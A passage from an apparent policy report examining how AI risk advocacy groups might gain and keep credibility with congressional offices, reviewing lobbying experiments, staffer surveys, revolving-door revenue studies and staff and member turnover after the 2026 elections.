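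This result doesn't fit well with the idea that offices mainly weigh a source's record, because the firm's record was the same on average for every group and only the setting changed. A dinner gives a lobbyist more time and a more attentive listener. It may also create a sense of obligation, or make people franker because nobody is watching. Grose and colleagues stress privacy, and their survey of registered lobbyists in ten states confirmed that social lobbying is a regular practice. Dinners cost less than years of briefings, so they might be one way to use money to gain credibility faster. But a public statement of support doesn't show that the legislator believed the firm, or would believe it the next time.

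### Six months in Congress

*Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, by Crowley, Scott and colleagues, reports the experiment closest to what research-minded AI groups do. It ran for about six months in the US Congress in 2019, with 96 offices and 226 researchers on child and family policy. Offices in the comparison group received publicly available research materials.

The other offices got a more elaborate service, which involved no lobbying. A trained policy associate met the staffers and asked what they were working on and what evidence they needed. The organizers then formed teams of researchers with the right expertise and taught them how Congress works and what the lobbying rules allow. The teams met the offices, and staffers could ask for fact sheets, testimony or comments on draft language. The organizers wanted offices to keep calling the researchers after the first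 request.

About 23% more of the offices in this programme introduced a child or family bill that referred to research, compared with the other offices. There had been no such difference in the six months before the trial. The programme didn't make offices more likely to introduce child and family bills, so its effect was on what the bills contained. The researchers influenced legislation within six months, though many of the offices had presumably never met them.

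However, coders counted bills that merely called for a new study as well as bills that cited findings, so an office could score without having learned anything from its visitors. Crowley and colleagues also surveyed the staffers, mostly legislative assistants. Those in the programme valued research 7% more as a way to understand issues (p = 0.04), but no more as a way to design policies or argue for them. One result at that level out of three comparisons is only modest evidence.

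The programme's advantages are also hard for an advocacy group to copy. The organizers came as neutral brokers, began by asking what the office wanted, and had no bill of their own, whereas AI risk groups usually do. Crowley and colleagues warn that the approach may not be feasible for many organizations that haven't already built relationships.

| Experiment | Messenger | Contact | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
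| Zelizer | Caucus intern | One meeting on four bills | Co-sponsorship up 5.4 points |
| Camp and colleagues, South | Caucus staffer | One meeting on four bills | Up 4.0 points, could be zero |
| Camp and colleagues, South | Citizen advocate | One meeting on four bills | Down 1.2 points, could be zero |
| Camp and colleagues, North | College lobbyist, association president | Emails and letters | No increase in supportive tweets |
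| Grose and colleagues | Lobbying firm | Social meeting | Public support up 12 points |
| Crowley and colleagues | Trained researchers | About six months of meetings and requests | About 23% more offices with bills referring to research |

The successful messengers were a caucus, a team of neutral experts and a firm that paid for dinner. The advocate in the South did not succeed, although he had spent years around the legislature and clearly cared about the subject. This result should worry AI risk groups a little, because they resemble him more than they resemble the caucus, though one advocate is a very small sample.

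### Whom staffers say they trust

Credibility appears far more important in surveys of staffers than in the experiments. GW Today's *Credibility on Capitol Hill* reports that only 2% of those surveyed said a lobbyist's powerful reputation, or a donation from the lobbyist's political action committee, was important in getting access to the member. The researcher concluded that reliable, consistent information mattered more.

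The 2% is hard to take at face value. Few Senate staffers would tell a pollster that donors get access first, and in a field experiment by Kalla and Broockman, donors did get better meetings.

The Public Affairs Council's *Surround Sound* asked 173 congressional staffers and federal employees which sources of policy information they trusted. Official sources ranked highest, according to Associations Now's *Associations, Think Tanks Have a Leg Up in Advocacy Game* (2019), with 90% trusting the Government Accountability Office and 88% the Congressional Research Service. About 80% trusted trade associations and 79% trusted think tanks, compared with 61% for lobbyists and 59% for individual businesses.

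A trade association's representative on Capitol Hill is usually a lobbyist, so 80% of these respondents might trust a person under one title and 61% might trust the same person under another. The answers seem to depend partly on labels. That is mildly good news for AI groups that can call themselves research organizations, but it is weak evidence of whether a particular group has earned its trust. The sample also mixes congressional staff with agency employees, who have different jobs.

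Staffers rarely answer surveys. LegBranch's *Congressional Capacity Survey* went to 8,485 people and drew 441 replies, about 5%. Its stated margin of error, 4.5 percentage points, covers random sampling error but not the possibility that the people who replied differ from those who didn't. Staffers who make time for an academic questionnaire may also be more receptive to academics. No public survey seems to have asked congressional staffers how far they trust groups that warn about AI.

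Survey experiments avoid some of these problems by randomly varying the question without telling respondents what is being compared. In one, 436 congressional staffers read about a petitioner whose identity, request and supporting evidence varied. They were no more willing to meet donors or lobbyists than constituents, but they were more likely to use information, and to recommend acting on it, when it came from a think tank that shared their ideology. So staffers separated access from credibility, much as theory suggests they should, and ideological agreement gave a source credibility without any shared history.

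### Who seems to speak for voters

Groups seem to have plenty of room to gain access in Hansen's way, by knowing a legislator's voters better than rivals do. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) reports an August 2016 survey that asked 101 chiefs of staff, legislative directors and other senior aides what share of their constituents supported five well-known policies. The aides were often badly wrong, and 91% underestimated support for background checks on gun sales. Aides who had worked in Congress longer did no better, and neither did aides whose bosses expected a close race.

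Aides who relied more on business and conservative groups than on unions and other mass-membership groups tended to be less accurate. This is only a correlation, and on most of these issues the business groups were also the conservative ones, so the survey can't separate the two. The survey does show that offices can keep relying on sources that leave them with a wrong picture. The aides had worked in Congress for nine years on average, which should have been long enough to notice the problem.

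Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues then asked the aides to imagine receiving letters about a bill. Some were told that the writers were employees of a large local company, some that they were ordinary constituents, and some that they belonged to a nonprofit citizens' group. Sixty-two per cent of aides thought the employees' letters were very or somewhat representative of constituents' opinions, compared with 34% for ordinary constituents and 29% for the citizens' group. More than a third of the aides told about the citizens' group called its letters not at all representative.

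Each version had only 17 to 36 respondents, and the researchers had not registered their hypotheses in advance. The gap in perceived representativeness is large enough that it is probably real, but the smaller differences in whether aides would mention the letters to their boss could be due to chance. The ranking is discouraging for AI risk groups, which often ask volunteers to write to Congress. An aide may take a hundred letters from members of a campaign as evidence about the campaign rather than the district. Letters from employees of a local hospital or power company who are worried about AI might do more, though it may be hard to find employees willing to write them.

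Another question in the same survey was meant to measure the effect of donations without requiring aides to admit to it. Half of the aides saw four statements, and the other half saw the same four plus a fifth, which said they had developed a new perspective on a policy after speaking with a group that had given their member a campaign contribution. All of them reported only how many statements they agreed with. The average was 2.84 for the four-statement list and 3.30 for the five-statement list, which implies that about 45% of aides agreed with the fifth statement. The estimate is extremely imprecise (the 95% confidence interval runs from below zero to 98%), and an aide could agree with the statement because of the group's argument rather than its donation.

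The other four statements, which may be more informative, were that the aide had gained a new perspective from a business representative, from a union representative, from a staffer in their own party and from a staffer in the other party. The average aide agreed with nearly three of them. Senior staffers evidently think that conversations change their minds, but the field experiments give some reason to doubt that the change lasts until the vote.

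### Research, parties and the witness table

A group will find it harder to earn standing with both parties if the parties read different research. Furnas, LaPira and Wang analysed about 640,000 policy documents that the federal government and think tanks published between 1995 and 2021, along with the scientific papers those documents cite. The two sides cited very few of the same papers, according to The Journalist's Resource. Both parties cited more research over the period, but Democratic-controlled committees and left-leaning think tanks were more likely to cite it than their counterparts on the right.

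A citation doesn't show that anyone believed the paper, since staff can add one to support a decision already made. Still, an AI group that gives both parties the same literature review shouldn't assume it will influence both equally. A Republican aide may not know any of the papers in it. The group would probably do better to find out which sources each office already uses, though this takes time and comes close to telling each side what it wants to hear.

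Hearings show whom committees choose to listen to in public. *How Are Politicians Informed?*, by Ban, Park and You, draws on records of 74,082 congressional hearings from 1960 to 2018, with 755,540 witnesses. Federal officials made up a quarter of witnesses, corporations and trade associations together about 15%, think tanks and universities 8.5%, and nonprofits 7.5%. The chair has the final say over the witness list, but since 1970 the minority has had the right to call its own witnesses on at least one day of a hearing.

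An invitation to testify gives a group access and is often a reward for agreeing with the chair, but the pattern of invitations also indicates when committees want expertise. Committees called more witnesses from think tanks, universities and government agencies when a hearing had no bill attached. When they were considering a specific bill, they turned more to trade associations, unions and membership groups, which could explain how it would affect people and help build a case for it. A technically strong AI group may therefore be sought out while a committee is exploring the subject, then lose its place to the Chamber of Commerce once there is a bill to debate.

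Ban and colleagues also found that when different parties held Congress and the presidency, committees invited fewer federal officials and more people from think tanks and universities. Once Democrats run the House under a Republican president, its committees may well have more room for outside AI experts than they did in 2026. That would be an opening for newcomers as much as for groups with long records. After Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, the committees that had relied most on Congress's own information invited far fewer technical and scientific witnesses. Although these committees now had more need for outside advice, they may no longer have known whom to call without in-house experts.

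### Testing a long record directly

None of the field experiments varied how long an office had known a source, or how often the source had been right. To test accumulated credibility, researchers would have to give similar offices different histories with the same group over at least one full Congress. The group would then make the same new claim to every office, and the researchers would record how each one responded.

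An advocacy group could test how accuracy affects its reputation with congressional offices, without lying to any of them, by sending them honest forecasts. It might make twelve forecasts over 18 months, on questions such as which safety tests a new AI model will fail, and send each office six chosen at random. If nine of the twelve came true, about one office in eleven would have seen six correct forecasts, and another one in eleven would have seen three right and three wrong. These two groups of offices would differ only by chance. Some other offices should get the same number of friendly emails with no forecasts, to show whether aides were responding to accuracy or just to a familiar name. Some aides would also leave during the experiment, and their successors' reactions would show whether knowledge of the group's record had been passed on.

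The main obstacle to such an experiment is the small number of offices. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 15% in the share of offices that act on a claim, researchers would need about 680 offices in each group, and Congress has only 535 members. They could measure several actions per office, as Zelizer did with 16 bills, or include state legislatures. They would also have to account for aides sharing information. If briefing one legislator influences the colleague at the next desk nearly as much, the comparison group will soon be informed too.

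A cheaper start would be a conjoint experiment, in which respondents choose between options whose features vary at random. The People Lab's *What policymakers want* (2026) describes a series of these with 1,713 local policymakers, who weighed different kinds of evidence when deciding whether to recommend expanding a policy. Researchers could show congressional aides pairs of imaginary AI groups that differed in age, past accuracy, funding, former staffers on the payroll and endorsements, and ask which one they would call before a markup. The choices would show roughly how much each feature matters relative to the others, such as how many years of accurate briefings one good endorsement is worth. The aides would still be describing their own behaviour, though, and might play down the influence of money and famous names as much as the respondents to the access survey did.

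## What lobbyists' earnings show about who owns a relationship

The field experiments on briefings lasted six months at most, which is too short to show what happens to a relationship when one person leaves. Lobbyists' careers last much longer, and US law requires lobbying firms to disclose what their clients pay. Economists have used those fees to estimate the monetary value of knowing someone in Congress, and how it changes when that person retires, switches committees or loses power.

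### Reading a price from the filings

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires a firm that lobbies for a client to report the client's name, the issues, the lobbyists who worked on them and the amount the client paid. Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, used these reports to follow about 37,000 lobbyists from 1999 to 2008. The reports don't include each lobbyist's earnings, so researchers have to divide up the fees. If a client pays $60,000 for three lobbyists to work on two issues, Bertrand and colleagues credit each lobbyist with $20,000, half of it for each issue. They can compare lobbyists who do similar work but differ in whom they know. If clients consistently pay more for the ones who know a committee chair, the difference is roughly the market price of that connection.

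An equal split treats a famous former senator and a junior associate as equally valuable. Ban, Palmer and Schneer (2019), in *From the Halls of Congress to K Street*, instead estimated how much each lobbyist added to a contract, and found that earlier measures had understated the value of the top performers. (K Street is shorthand for the Washington lobbying business.)

The filings also leave out some people who lobby, because anyone who spends less than 20% of their working time for a client on lobbying doesn't have to register, and nobody independently checks their estimate. *Shadow Lobbyists* (d'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2023) found that a firm's lobbying revenue rose by 10–20% when former members or aides joined it without registering. Unregistered colleagues therefore probably bring in some of the revenue that researchers credit to registered lobbyists.

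The biggest limitation is that fees measure what clients, usually companies or interest groups, will pay for access, whether or not the office believes the lobbyist. Fees also provide no direct evidence about the four in ten lobbyists who work in-house for the organization they represent, because no outside client pays for them. The same is true of analysts whom AI risk groups employ and send to Congress. Still, fees are the best available record of how long a connection keeps its value, which matters to any group whose access depends on a few people.

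### When a senator leaves

A former aide who becomes a lobbyist brings knowledge of how Congress works and a personal tie to the old boss, either of which could explain high fees. Sunlight Foundation's *Whose former staffers make the most as lobbyists?* (2014) reports that the median revolving-door lobbyist who named a specific congressional office in their filings brought in $87,680 more than the median one who didn't. But the lobbyists who named an office may also have been more experienced.

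Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving door lobbyists*, separated the value of lobbyists' connections from the value of their policy knowledge by looking at what happens when a lobbyist's former boss leaves Congress. The lobbyist knows as much about policy as before but has lost that connection in office. By Bertrand and colleagues' count, the data covered 1,354 pairs of lobbyists and the politicians they had once worked for. Lobbyists who had worked for a senator immediately lost 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. The loss lasted at least three years, according to *The Power of K Street*, by the same researchers.

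They put the loss at $177,000 a year for a typical lobbyist's practice, which implies revenue of about $740,000 before the senator left. These figures are the practice's revenue, not the lobbyist's personal income. The Cato Institute's *Economists can actually measure the value of insider connections* points out that several lobbyists often share a contract and each gets only part of the proceeds.

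Two other explanations for the fall look unlikely. One is that weaker aides tend to work for weaker senators, so both were already in decline. In that case revenue should have slid gradually before the senator's exit, but it dropped sharply from one half-year to the next. The other is that senators time their retirements in ways that track their former aides' fortunes. But the same sharp fall occurred in a small group of unexpected exits, according to the working paper as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010).

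The loss was larger when the departing senator was senior or sat on powerful committees. An earlier version of *Revolving Door Lobbyists* found that lobbyists with ties to House members lost revenue only if the member was senior or sat on an important committee. A junior representative may trust a former aide as much as a committee chair does, yet clients seem to pay little for that trust. A senator who has just retired presumably still trusts the former aide. The 24% therefore mainly reflects what clients paid for a connection to someone in power, and it should not be treated as a measure of lost trust. *The revolving door* (Draca, 2012) acknowledges that the study does not show that clients had been getting results for their money.

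A 24% loss means that the average lobbyist kept about three-quarters of their revenue. Knowledge of policy, ties to other offices and the reputation of the lobbyist's firm could all have helped. The true loss may be somewhat larger, because former aides were more likely to quit lobbying after their old boss left, and those who quit may have been losing the most. Even so, a loss of this size when one person leaves fits the idea that standing erodes with departures, but doesn't suggest that it disappears.

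### Ties between staffers

When a senator retires, the office closes, and the lobbyist's old colleagues there have to find other jobs. Part of the lost revenue may therefore come from losing ties to those colleagues as well as to the senator. McCrain, in *Cashing In On Connections*, looked at ties to staff separately. For each staffer who became a lobbyist, McCrain counted the people who had ever shared a congressional office with them and still worked in Congress during the lobbyist's first year in the new job.

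Lobbyists with more of these ties brought in more revenue. Those with 128 ties were predicted to bring in $155,000 more a year than those with 70, the average, or about $2,700 per extra tie. For lobbyists with certain backgrounds, the predicted gain was as high as $360,000. These comparisons controlled for job titles and which chamber the lobbyist had worked in. But people with many colleagues may also be unusually ambitious or sociable, so the ties themselves may be worth less than that, and people who shared an office weren't necessarily friends.

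The finding fits how offices work. If aides write the memos and decide which outsiders get a meeting, clients should pay for lobbyists who know aides, and apparently they do. The finding also suggests that an AI group that knows a senator but nobody on the staff has a weak connection, and that a group that knows thirty aides in thirty offices may have a good one even if it has never met a member.

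Recent contact seems to be especially valuable. A 2007 law bars staffers who earned at least 75% of a member's salary from contacting their former employers in Congress for a year after they leave. The threshold was about $130,000 at the member's salary of $174,000 given in Sunlight Foundation's *K Street pays top dollar for revolving door talent* (2014). Wirsching found that staffers began to keep their pay just below the threshold, and that those who avoided the ban this way were more likely to become lobbyists and earned substantially more when they did. Some staffers were evidently willing to forgo a raise so they could contact their old office as soon as they left.

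Ban, Palmer and Schneer found that former congressional staffers earned more than their peers when politics was uncertain, while former members of Congress earned more in general. To check that serving in Congress caused the members' higher earnings, they compared candidates who had narrowly won election with candidates who had narrowly lost. Luck largely decides very close races, so the two groups should have been similar in other ways. The winners later generated more lobbying revenue.

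Uncertainty raises the price of former staffers, perhaps because clients want someone who can tell them what Congress is about to do. Raffiee (2017), in *Employee Mobility and Interfirm Relationship Transfer*, quotes a lobbyist at Patton Boggs who thought informing clients was even more important than informing the government. To the extent that fees pay for this information, they have little to do with whether congressional offices believe the lobbyist. Demand for it would also make former staffers expensive just when an AI bill is moving and a new group most wants to hire one.

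### Connections against expertise

Bertrand and colleagues wanted to know whether lobbyists mainly offer expertise or connections. They counted a lobbyist as connected to a politician if the lobbyist had donated to the politician's campaign. The median donation was only $500, so they treated it as a sign of an existing relationship rather than a way to buy one. The measure misses many relationships. It picked up 52% of the 21 people whom the *New York Times* had identified as close to the Republican congressman John Boehner, and about 40% of the lobbyist-politician pairs in Blanes i Vidal and colleagues' data.

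Bertrand and colleagues then looked at legislators who changed committees. When a friendly legislator moves to a defence committee, a health lobbyist should stay with health if lobbyists sell expertise, but start working on defence if they sell access. On average, connected lobbyists did follow the legislator, taking up between 17% and 77% more of the new issues than unconnected lobbyists did, depending on which other differences the researchers allowed for. Lobbyists followed only legislators of their own party, and specialists followed less than others.

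AI risk groups can't follow a legislator to new issues. If the senator who championed their bill leaves Commerce for Agriculture, a group that works only on AI will have much less to discuss with that office, even if the two get on well. The senator who fills the seat on Commerce may bring lobbyists who have never worked on AI but have known the senator for ten years.

Connections also earned a steadier premium than specialization. Clients paid 8–10% more for a contract if at least one lobbyist on it had a connection to a politician who worked on the issue, and 3–5% more if at least one specialized in the issue. A connection added about $5,000 to $6,300 to the average contract report, which was worth $63,200. When Bertrand and colleagues compared individual lobbyists who had been active for at least six years, connections still earned a premium but specialization did not. Republican lobbyists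 brought in up to 30% more than Democratic ones at the start of George W. Bush's second term, when Republicans controlled Congress and the White House.

The definition of a specialist here is generous, covering anyone who does at least a quarter of their work on the same issue every year. Offices may also still value knowledge highly despite the small premium, because lobbying firms may be able to get it cheaply. Bertrand and colleagues suggest that firms can bring in experts from industry or universities when they need them. A chip company, for example, has plenty of engineers but may not have anyone whose call a committee's chief counsel will return.

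Connections might be expensive because they make a lobbyist credible. Bertrand and colleagues lean towards this view, arguing that clients would hardly pay such fees to people who only pass on messages. They quote Boehner, who later became Speaker of the House, saying in 2006 that many of the lobbyists who visited him were complete mysteries, and that only a long personal relationship let him tell which ones were honest. His account closely matches the claim that standing builds with repeated dealings. But a politician's time is scarce, and access to it could fetch the same fees even if the politician believed every visitor equally.

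Bertrand and colleagues' estimates imply that if spending on an issue doubled, the number of lobbyists working on it would rise by about 40%, while the share of specialists among them would fall by about 1.5 percentage points. That fall is small, but specialists' average revenue didn't rise when spending surged either. So a surge of interest in AI will not necessarily make offices more dependent on the people who have studied it longest. It may mostly bring them visits from lobbyists who previously worked on other issues.

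### Experts who cross party lines

Specialists did have one advantage, in that a larger share of their connections crossed party lines. About 26% of the specialists connected to a given politician belonged to the opposite party, compared with about 17% of the non-specialists. The share was 27% against 12% for Democratic politicians, and between 26% and 27% against 22% for Republicans.

Bertrand and colleagues take this as evidence that politicians want information from specialists. They draw on a theoretical result by Krishna and Morgan that a politician can learn more from two lobbyists with opposite biases than from one, because each makes it harder for the other to exaggerate. Both lobbyists also do better than if only one had spoken. If that holds in practice, an AI risk group has less reason to worry when an office also hears from an AI company, because the company's presence may make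 the group's warning easier to believe.

This may be the most important result for AI experts, because they mostly can't earn a premium in the other ways. They can't change subjects to follow a friend, and a connection to one party becomes less useful when the other takes over, as Democrats are about to in the House. Most bills also need votes from both parties to pass the Senate. Standing that comes from being useful on a technical subject is one of the few kinds that might survive a change of majority, and the kind AI experts are best placed to build.

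This evidence is indirect, though, because a connection still means that a lobbyist gave a politician money, not that the politician listened. A farm specialist has to deal with whoever chairs the agriculture committee and may donate across party lines for that reason, whereas a generalist can choose to work only with allies. This could produce the same pattern even if politicians didn't value expertise. Expertise may help lobbyists get a hearing from politicians in the other party, but specialists from the opposite party made up only 7.6% of a typical politician's connected lobbyists, while non-specialists from the politician's own party made up 59%.

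### Whether the client follows the lobbyist

Relationships can also end when someone on the lobbying side leaves. Raffiee used filings from 1998 to 2014 to study what happened when lobbyists changed firms, covering 1,859 lobbyists, 2,145 moves and 18,305 client relationships. Raffiee counted a client as following a lobbyist if it hired the lobbyist's new firm in the next half-year and had never used that firm before.

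When lobbyists changed firms, only about 14% of their clients followed. In 58% of moves, the lobbyist brought no clients. If relationships belonged mainly to individual lobbyists, far more clients should have followed. But in 93% of cases, at least one other lobbyist at the old firm had been working for the client, so the client could stay and still deal with someone familiar. The low average is therefore weaker evidence about clients who relied on a single lobbyist.

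A client was about 1.8 percentage points more likely to follow the lobbyist for each extra half-year they had worked together, and about 1 point less likely for each extra half-year it had been with the firm. Two more years with the same lobbyist at the same firm would therefore raise the chance by about 3 points. Loyalty to both seems to grow over time, but loyalty to the lobbyist grows somewhat faster.

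The size of the team mattered more. For each additional lobbyist on a client's team, the chance that the client would follow a departing lobbyist fell by about 2.5 percentage points, and the effect was stronger for teams of specialists. Clients may have doubted that one member of such a team could do the work alone. But when several colleagues left together, their clients were much more likely to go with them.

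The lobbyists in Raffiee's study chose when to move, and some may have checked first that a client would follow. But the main pattern held when Raffiee compared different clients of the same lobbyist in the same move. The lobbyist's talent or connections therefore can't explain the pattern, though differences between the clients might.

By analogy, an AI group would keep more of its standing with an office if the office knew several of its people. If the group always sends the same analyst to a committee, it risks losing that relationship when the analyst quits. If two or three colleagues with different strengths share the meetings, the committee's aides have reasons to keep calling the group after one of them leaves. The risk is greatest when the whole team leaves to start something new. A new organization that recruits such a team might begin with years of trust already built.

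An organization can even benefit when an employee leaves. Egerod and McCrain found that a lobbying firm's revenue rose by 36% after one of its lobbyists took a job in government, which gave the firm a contact there.

The analogy with clients is limited because legislative offices don't pay for the relationship. A company that hires a lobbyist's new firm will often stop paying the old one. But if a trusted analyst moves to a rival group, an aide can take calls from both groups, so the analyst's new employer may gain standing without the old one losing any.

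## Staff departures, elections and the loss of relationships

A group can keep all its analysts and still lose its contacts in Congress, because aides change jobs and legislators retire or lose elections. Lobbyists' revenue falls by 24% when a senator they used to work for leaves the Senate, which gives a rough measure of how much one departure matters. The total effect on a group depends on how often departures happen. Data on staff turnover are patchy, but turnover among members is known precisely and is unusually high after the November 2026 elections.

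### How long aides stay

LegiStorm, which tracks congressional aides and their pay, published the most recent figures on staff turnover in *Congress and state legislatures 2025 in review*. House offices had an average turnover index of 0.72 in 2025, compared with 0.29 for Senate offices. The index gives more weight to higher-paid posts such as chief of staff, according to Axios' *House staffer turnover hit decades high in 2021* (2022), so it isn't the share of aides who left. Representative Victoria Spartz's office scored five times the House average, which would be 360% if the index were a share. The index still suggests that House offices lose people about two and a half times as fast as Senate offices, so a relationship with a senator's aide should usually last longer.

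Staff turnover is much higher in some years than in others. In 2021, during the pandemic and after the attack on the Capitol, 55% more House staffers left their jobs than in the year before, and 2022 was the second-worst year since at least 2001, according to the Washington Examiner's *House staff turnover stuck at second worst rate ever*. Over the longer period from 2006 to 2016, however, Senate aides' tenures mostly lengthened and House aides' tenures mostly stayed the same, according to Congressional Research Service studies summarised in LegBranch's *How Long Do House and Senate Staff Stay In Their Jobs?* (2016). These studies measure time in a particular position, as Petersen and Eckman (2016) explain in *Staff Tenure in Selected Positions in Senators’ Offices, 2006-2016*. A legislative correspondent who becomes a legislative assistant in the same office therefore starts again at zero,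 even though an outside group still has its contact there.

Pay gives junior aides a reason to move. In 2024 the median House legislative assistant earned $78,605 and the median legislative director $120,715, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Staff Pay, Selected Positions in House Member and Committee Offices, 2024*. An office usually has several assistants and only one director, so an assistant who wants that raise often has to go elsewhere. Assistants also take many of the meetings with outside groups, so the aides an AI group knows best are probably among the most likely to leave. Interns leave even sooner. More than 5,750 of them worked in House members' offices in 2025, and interns and other temporary staff made up about 19% of the House's workforce capacity, compared with about 21% for legislative staff, according to First Branch Forecast's *When Interns Become Infrastructure*.

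Staff turnover varies widely between committees. It was 50% on the Senate Rules Committee and 8% on its House counterpart, according to LegBranch's *How do congressional committee staff turnover rates compare to personal staff turnover?*. Seven of the ten committees with the highest turnover were in the Senate, even though senators' personal offices are more stable than House members'. The Congressional Research Service's *Staff Tenure in Selected Positions in House Committees, 2006-2016* notes that a change of committee leadership can also end aides' jobs abruptly.

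LegiStorm counted 866 members and staffers who left Congress to lobby in 2025, 60% more than in 2024 and above the previous record of 777, set in 2007. Only 125 people moved from lobbying to Congress. Of these, 91 were Republicans and 31 were Democrats, which makes sense after Republicans' victories in 2024. If Democrats hire in the same way in 2027, some of their new aides will be former lobbyists who already have firm views about which lobbyists to trust.

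### Who is leaving after the 2026 elections

When the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, 110 of the 435 representatives and 19 of the 100 senators will not return. That is nearly one member in four, the highest share since at least 2013, according to ABC News' *110 House members and 19 senators will not return to their seats* (2026). In the House, 37 Republicans lost the general election, 11 members across the two parties lost primaries, and most of the rest retired or ran for another office. Eight senators lost and eleven didn't run again.

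A few of these people are still useful contacts. House members won about half of the open Senate seats, so an outside group that knew one of them now knows a senator. Brookings' *House retirement wave signals deep institutional frustration* (2026) found in April that more than half of the retiring House Republicans were seeking state or local office, where they might still work on AI laws. These Republicans had served only five terms on average, so outside groups are losing some members fairly early in their careers.

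Other departures end very long relationships. Steny Hoyer, Dick Durbin, Mitch McConnell and Nancy Pelosi, who have all been in Congress since the 1980s, are leaving (Green and Hunter, 2026, *Congress gets a historic overhaul from every direction*). LegiStorm's list of the Senate offices with the most former staff in lobbying includes McConnell's and Durbin's, with 70 each, and John Cornyn's, with 69. Cornyn lost a primary. If the earlier estimate still holds, these roughly 200 former aides could lose about a quarter of their revenue on average.

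The people replacing them may not stay long. Radcliffe and Marriner (2026), in *How “wave babies” took over Congress*, count at least 109 new House members, compared with an average of 81 per election since 2016 and 58 between 1998 and 2016. In the past, 60% of new House members were still in their seats after three terms, a loss of about 8% a year. Among those who arrived in a wave election for the winning party and had never held elected office, only 37% were, a loss of about 15% a year. About 43% of the new House Democrats counted so far have never held elected office.

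### New chairs, old contacts

Democrats will control both chambers, with at least 250 House and 54 Senate seats, according to K&L Gates' *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026), so they will chair the committees in both. Seniority is the main factor in choosing Senate chairs, according to Jenner & Block's *Democrats Flip the Senate*, so many of the new chairs will be former ranking members whom outside groups could have been briefing for years.

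Maria Cantwell, the ranking member on Senate Commerce, published a framework for AI regulation in October that includes a role for federal testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Elizabeth Warren, the ranking member on Senate Banking, features in CBS News' *These Massachusetts Democrats are set to chair powerful congressional committees in 2027* (2026). Sheldon Whitehouse plans to succeed Durbin on Senate Judiciary. Robert Garcia, the ranking member on House Oversight, expects to become its chair.

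K&L Gates adds that members of the minority usually keep their committee seats when their party takes over. An election can therefore change how useful a group's contacts are even when none of them leaves. On Senate Banking, for example, Tim Scott's office will matter much less to AI chip bills from January, and Warren's will matter much more. A group that briefed only the majority's staff in 2025 and 2026 has a serious problem, while one that briefed both sides may be better off than before, even if many of its Republican contacts lose their committee jobs.

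AI also came up in the contest to lead the Senate. Hickenlooper (2026), a Democratic senator from Colorado, wrote to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen that the next majority leader should have a plan for AI regulation on the first day, and that the Senate should consider a select committee on AI. Van Hollen replied with a plan for a joint committee and mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). A new committee would have to assemble a staff, and no outside group would have a long history with it, though some would know the people it hired.

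### What happens to 100 contacts

Suppose a group has good relations with 100 aides, and 30% of them leave each year. It has 70 left after one year, 49 after two and 24 after four. To stay at 100, it has to win over 30 new aides every year. If each takes three meetings, that is 90 meetings a year. This is more than the 50 to 70 that Akash held in mid-2023, but manageable for one person working full time.

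The 30% figure is an assumption. The table below uses measured rates where they exist. It treats the committee figures as annual and spreads members' 2026 departures evenly over two years. The row for senators' aides assumes that LegiStorm's index reflects how likely Senate aides are to leave compared with House aides.

| Contacts | Lost each year | Left after two years | Left after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
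| House Rules Committee staff | 8% | 85 | 72 |
| Senators, at the 2026 rate | 10% | 81 | 66 |
| Senators' aides, if House aides leave at 30% | 12% | 77 | 60 |
| House members, at the 2026 rate | 14% | 75 | 56 |
| House aides, assumed | 30% | 49 | 24 |
| Senate Rules Committee staff | 50% | 25 | 6 |

The row for House members overstates the losses for a normal Congress. At the average of 81 newcomers per election since 2016, a group that had relationships with 100 House members would keep 81 of them after two years and 66 after four.

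Aides can also lose their jobs when their member leaves office. If the 30% covers only aides who leave offices that stay open, and a quarter of House members leave at the end of the two years, the 49 remaining contacts fall to about 37. But applying a single average rate to all aides exaggerates long-run losses. Suppose half of the aides have a 50% chance of leaving each year and the other half have a 10% chance. The average is still 30% in the first year, but 53 contacts remain after two years and 36 after four, because the aides most likely to leave go first and the rest tend to stay.

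These turnover rates make it hard to build trust through accuracy alone. In the earlier worked example, an aide needed about 20 months to check ten claims. If 30% of aides leave each year, only 55% would still be in their posts by then, compared with 81% if 12% leave. Credibility built this way therefore looks much more achievable with Senate staff than with House staff, unless House aides check claims more often or hear about a group's record from others.

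Turnover also limits how far ahead an established group can get. If 30% of aides leave each year, a group with 100 contacts must win over 30 new ones annually to stay level. A newcomer that wins over the same number would have 51 contacts after two years and 76 after four. If only 12% leave, the established group needs 12 new contacts a year, and a newcomer adding 12 a year would have 23 after two years and 40 after four. So the more often aides leave, the more a group's standing depends on recent work rather than on contacts built up over many years. This calculation ignores how deep each relationship is, which probably makes the newcomer's position look slightly better than it is.

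### What turnover did to lobbyists in the states

State legislatures are a better test than Congress because their turnover has varied far more. In Michigan, the share of new legislators rose from about 20% in 2001 to 60% in 2003. Some states also have term limits, which cap how long a legislator can serve.

In *K Street on main*, Strickland and Crosson (2022) collected lists of registered lobbyists and their clients from across the states for 1986 to 2013. They reasoned that a lobbyist with many clients is mostly selling relationships, which are as useful to a hospital as to a brewery, whereas policy expertise appeals to fewer clients. Turnover should therefore leave fewer clients sharing the same lobbyists if it destroys relationships, but it should have the opposite effect if clients mainly want expertise and new legislators need more of it.

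They measured this with network density, the share of possible client pairs that have a lobbyist in common. A list with *g* clients has *g*(*g* − 1)/2 possible pairs. In an extract of 20 clients from Alaska's list for 2000, three of the 190 possible pairs shared a lobbyist, a density of 0.016. The average state's density rose from 0.017 in 1989 to 0.032 in 2011.

Strickland and Crosson compared each state with itself over time, allowing for national trends, and found that density fell by 0.0046 when turnover rose by about 10 percentage points. In a state with 100 clients and 248 links between them, that would remove about 23 links. A jump in turnover from 10% to 40% would remove about 67. Strickland and Crosson describe the 23 links as contracts, but the number of lost contracts could be much smaller, because when a lobbyist with ten clients loses one, nine links disappear.

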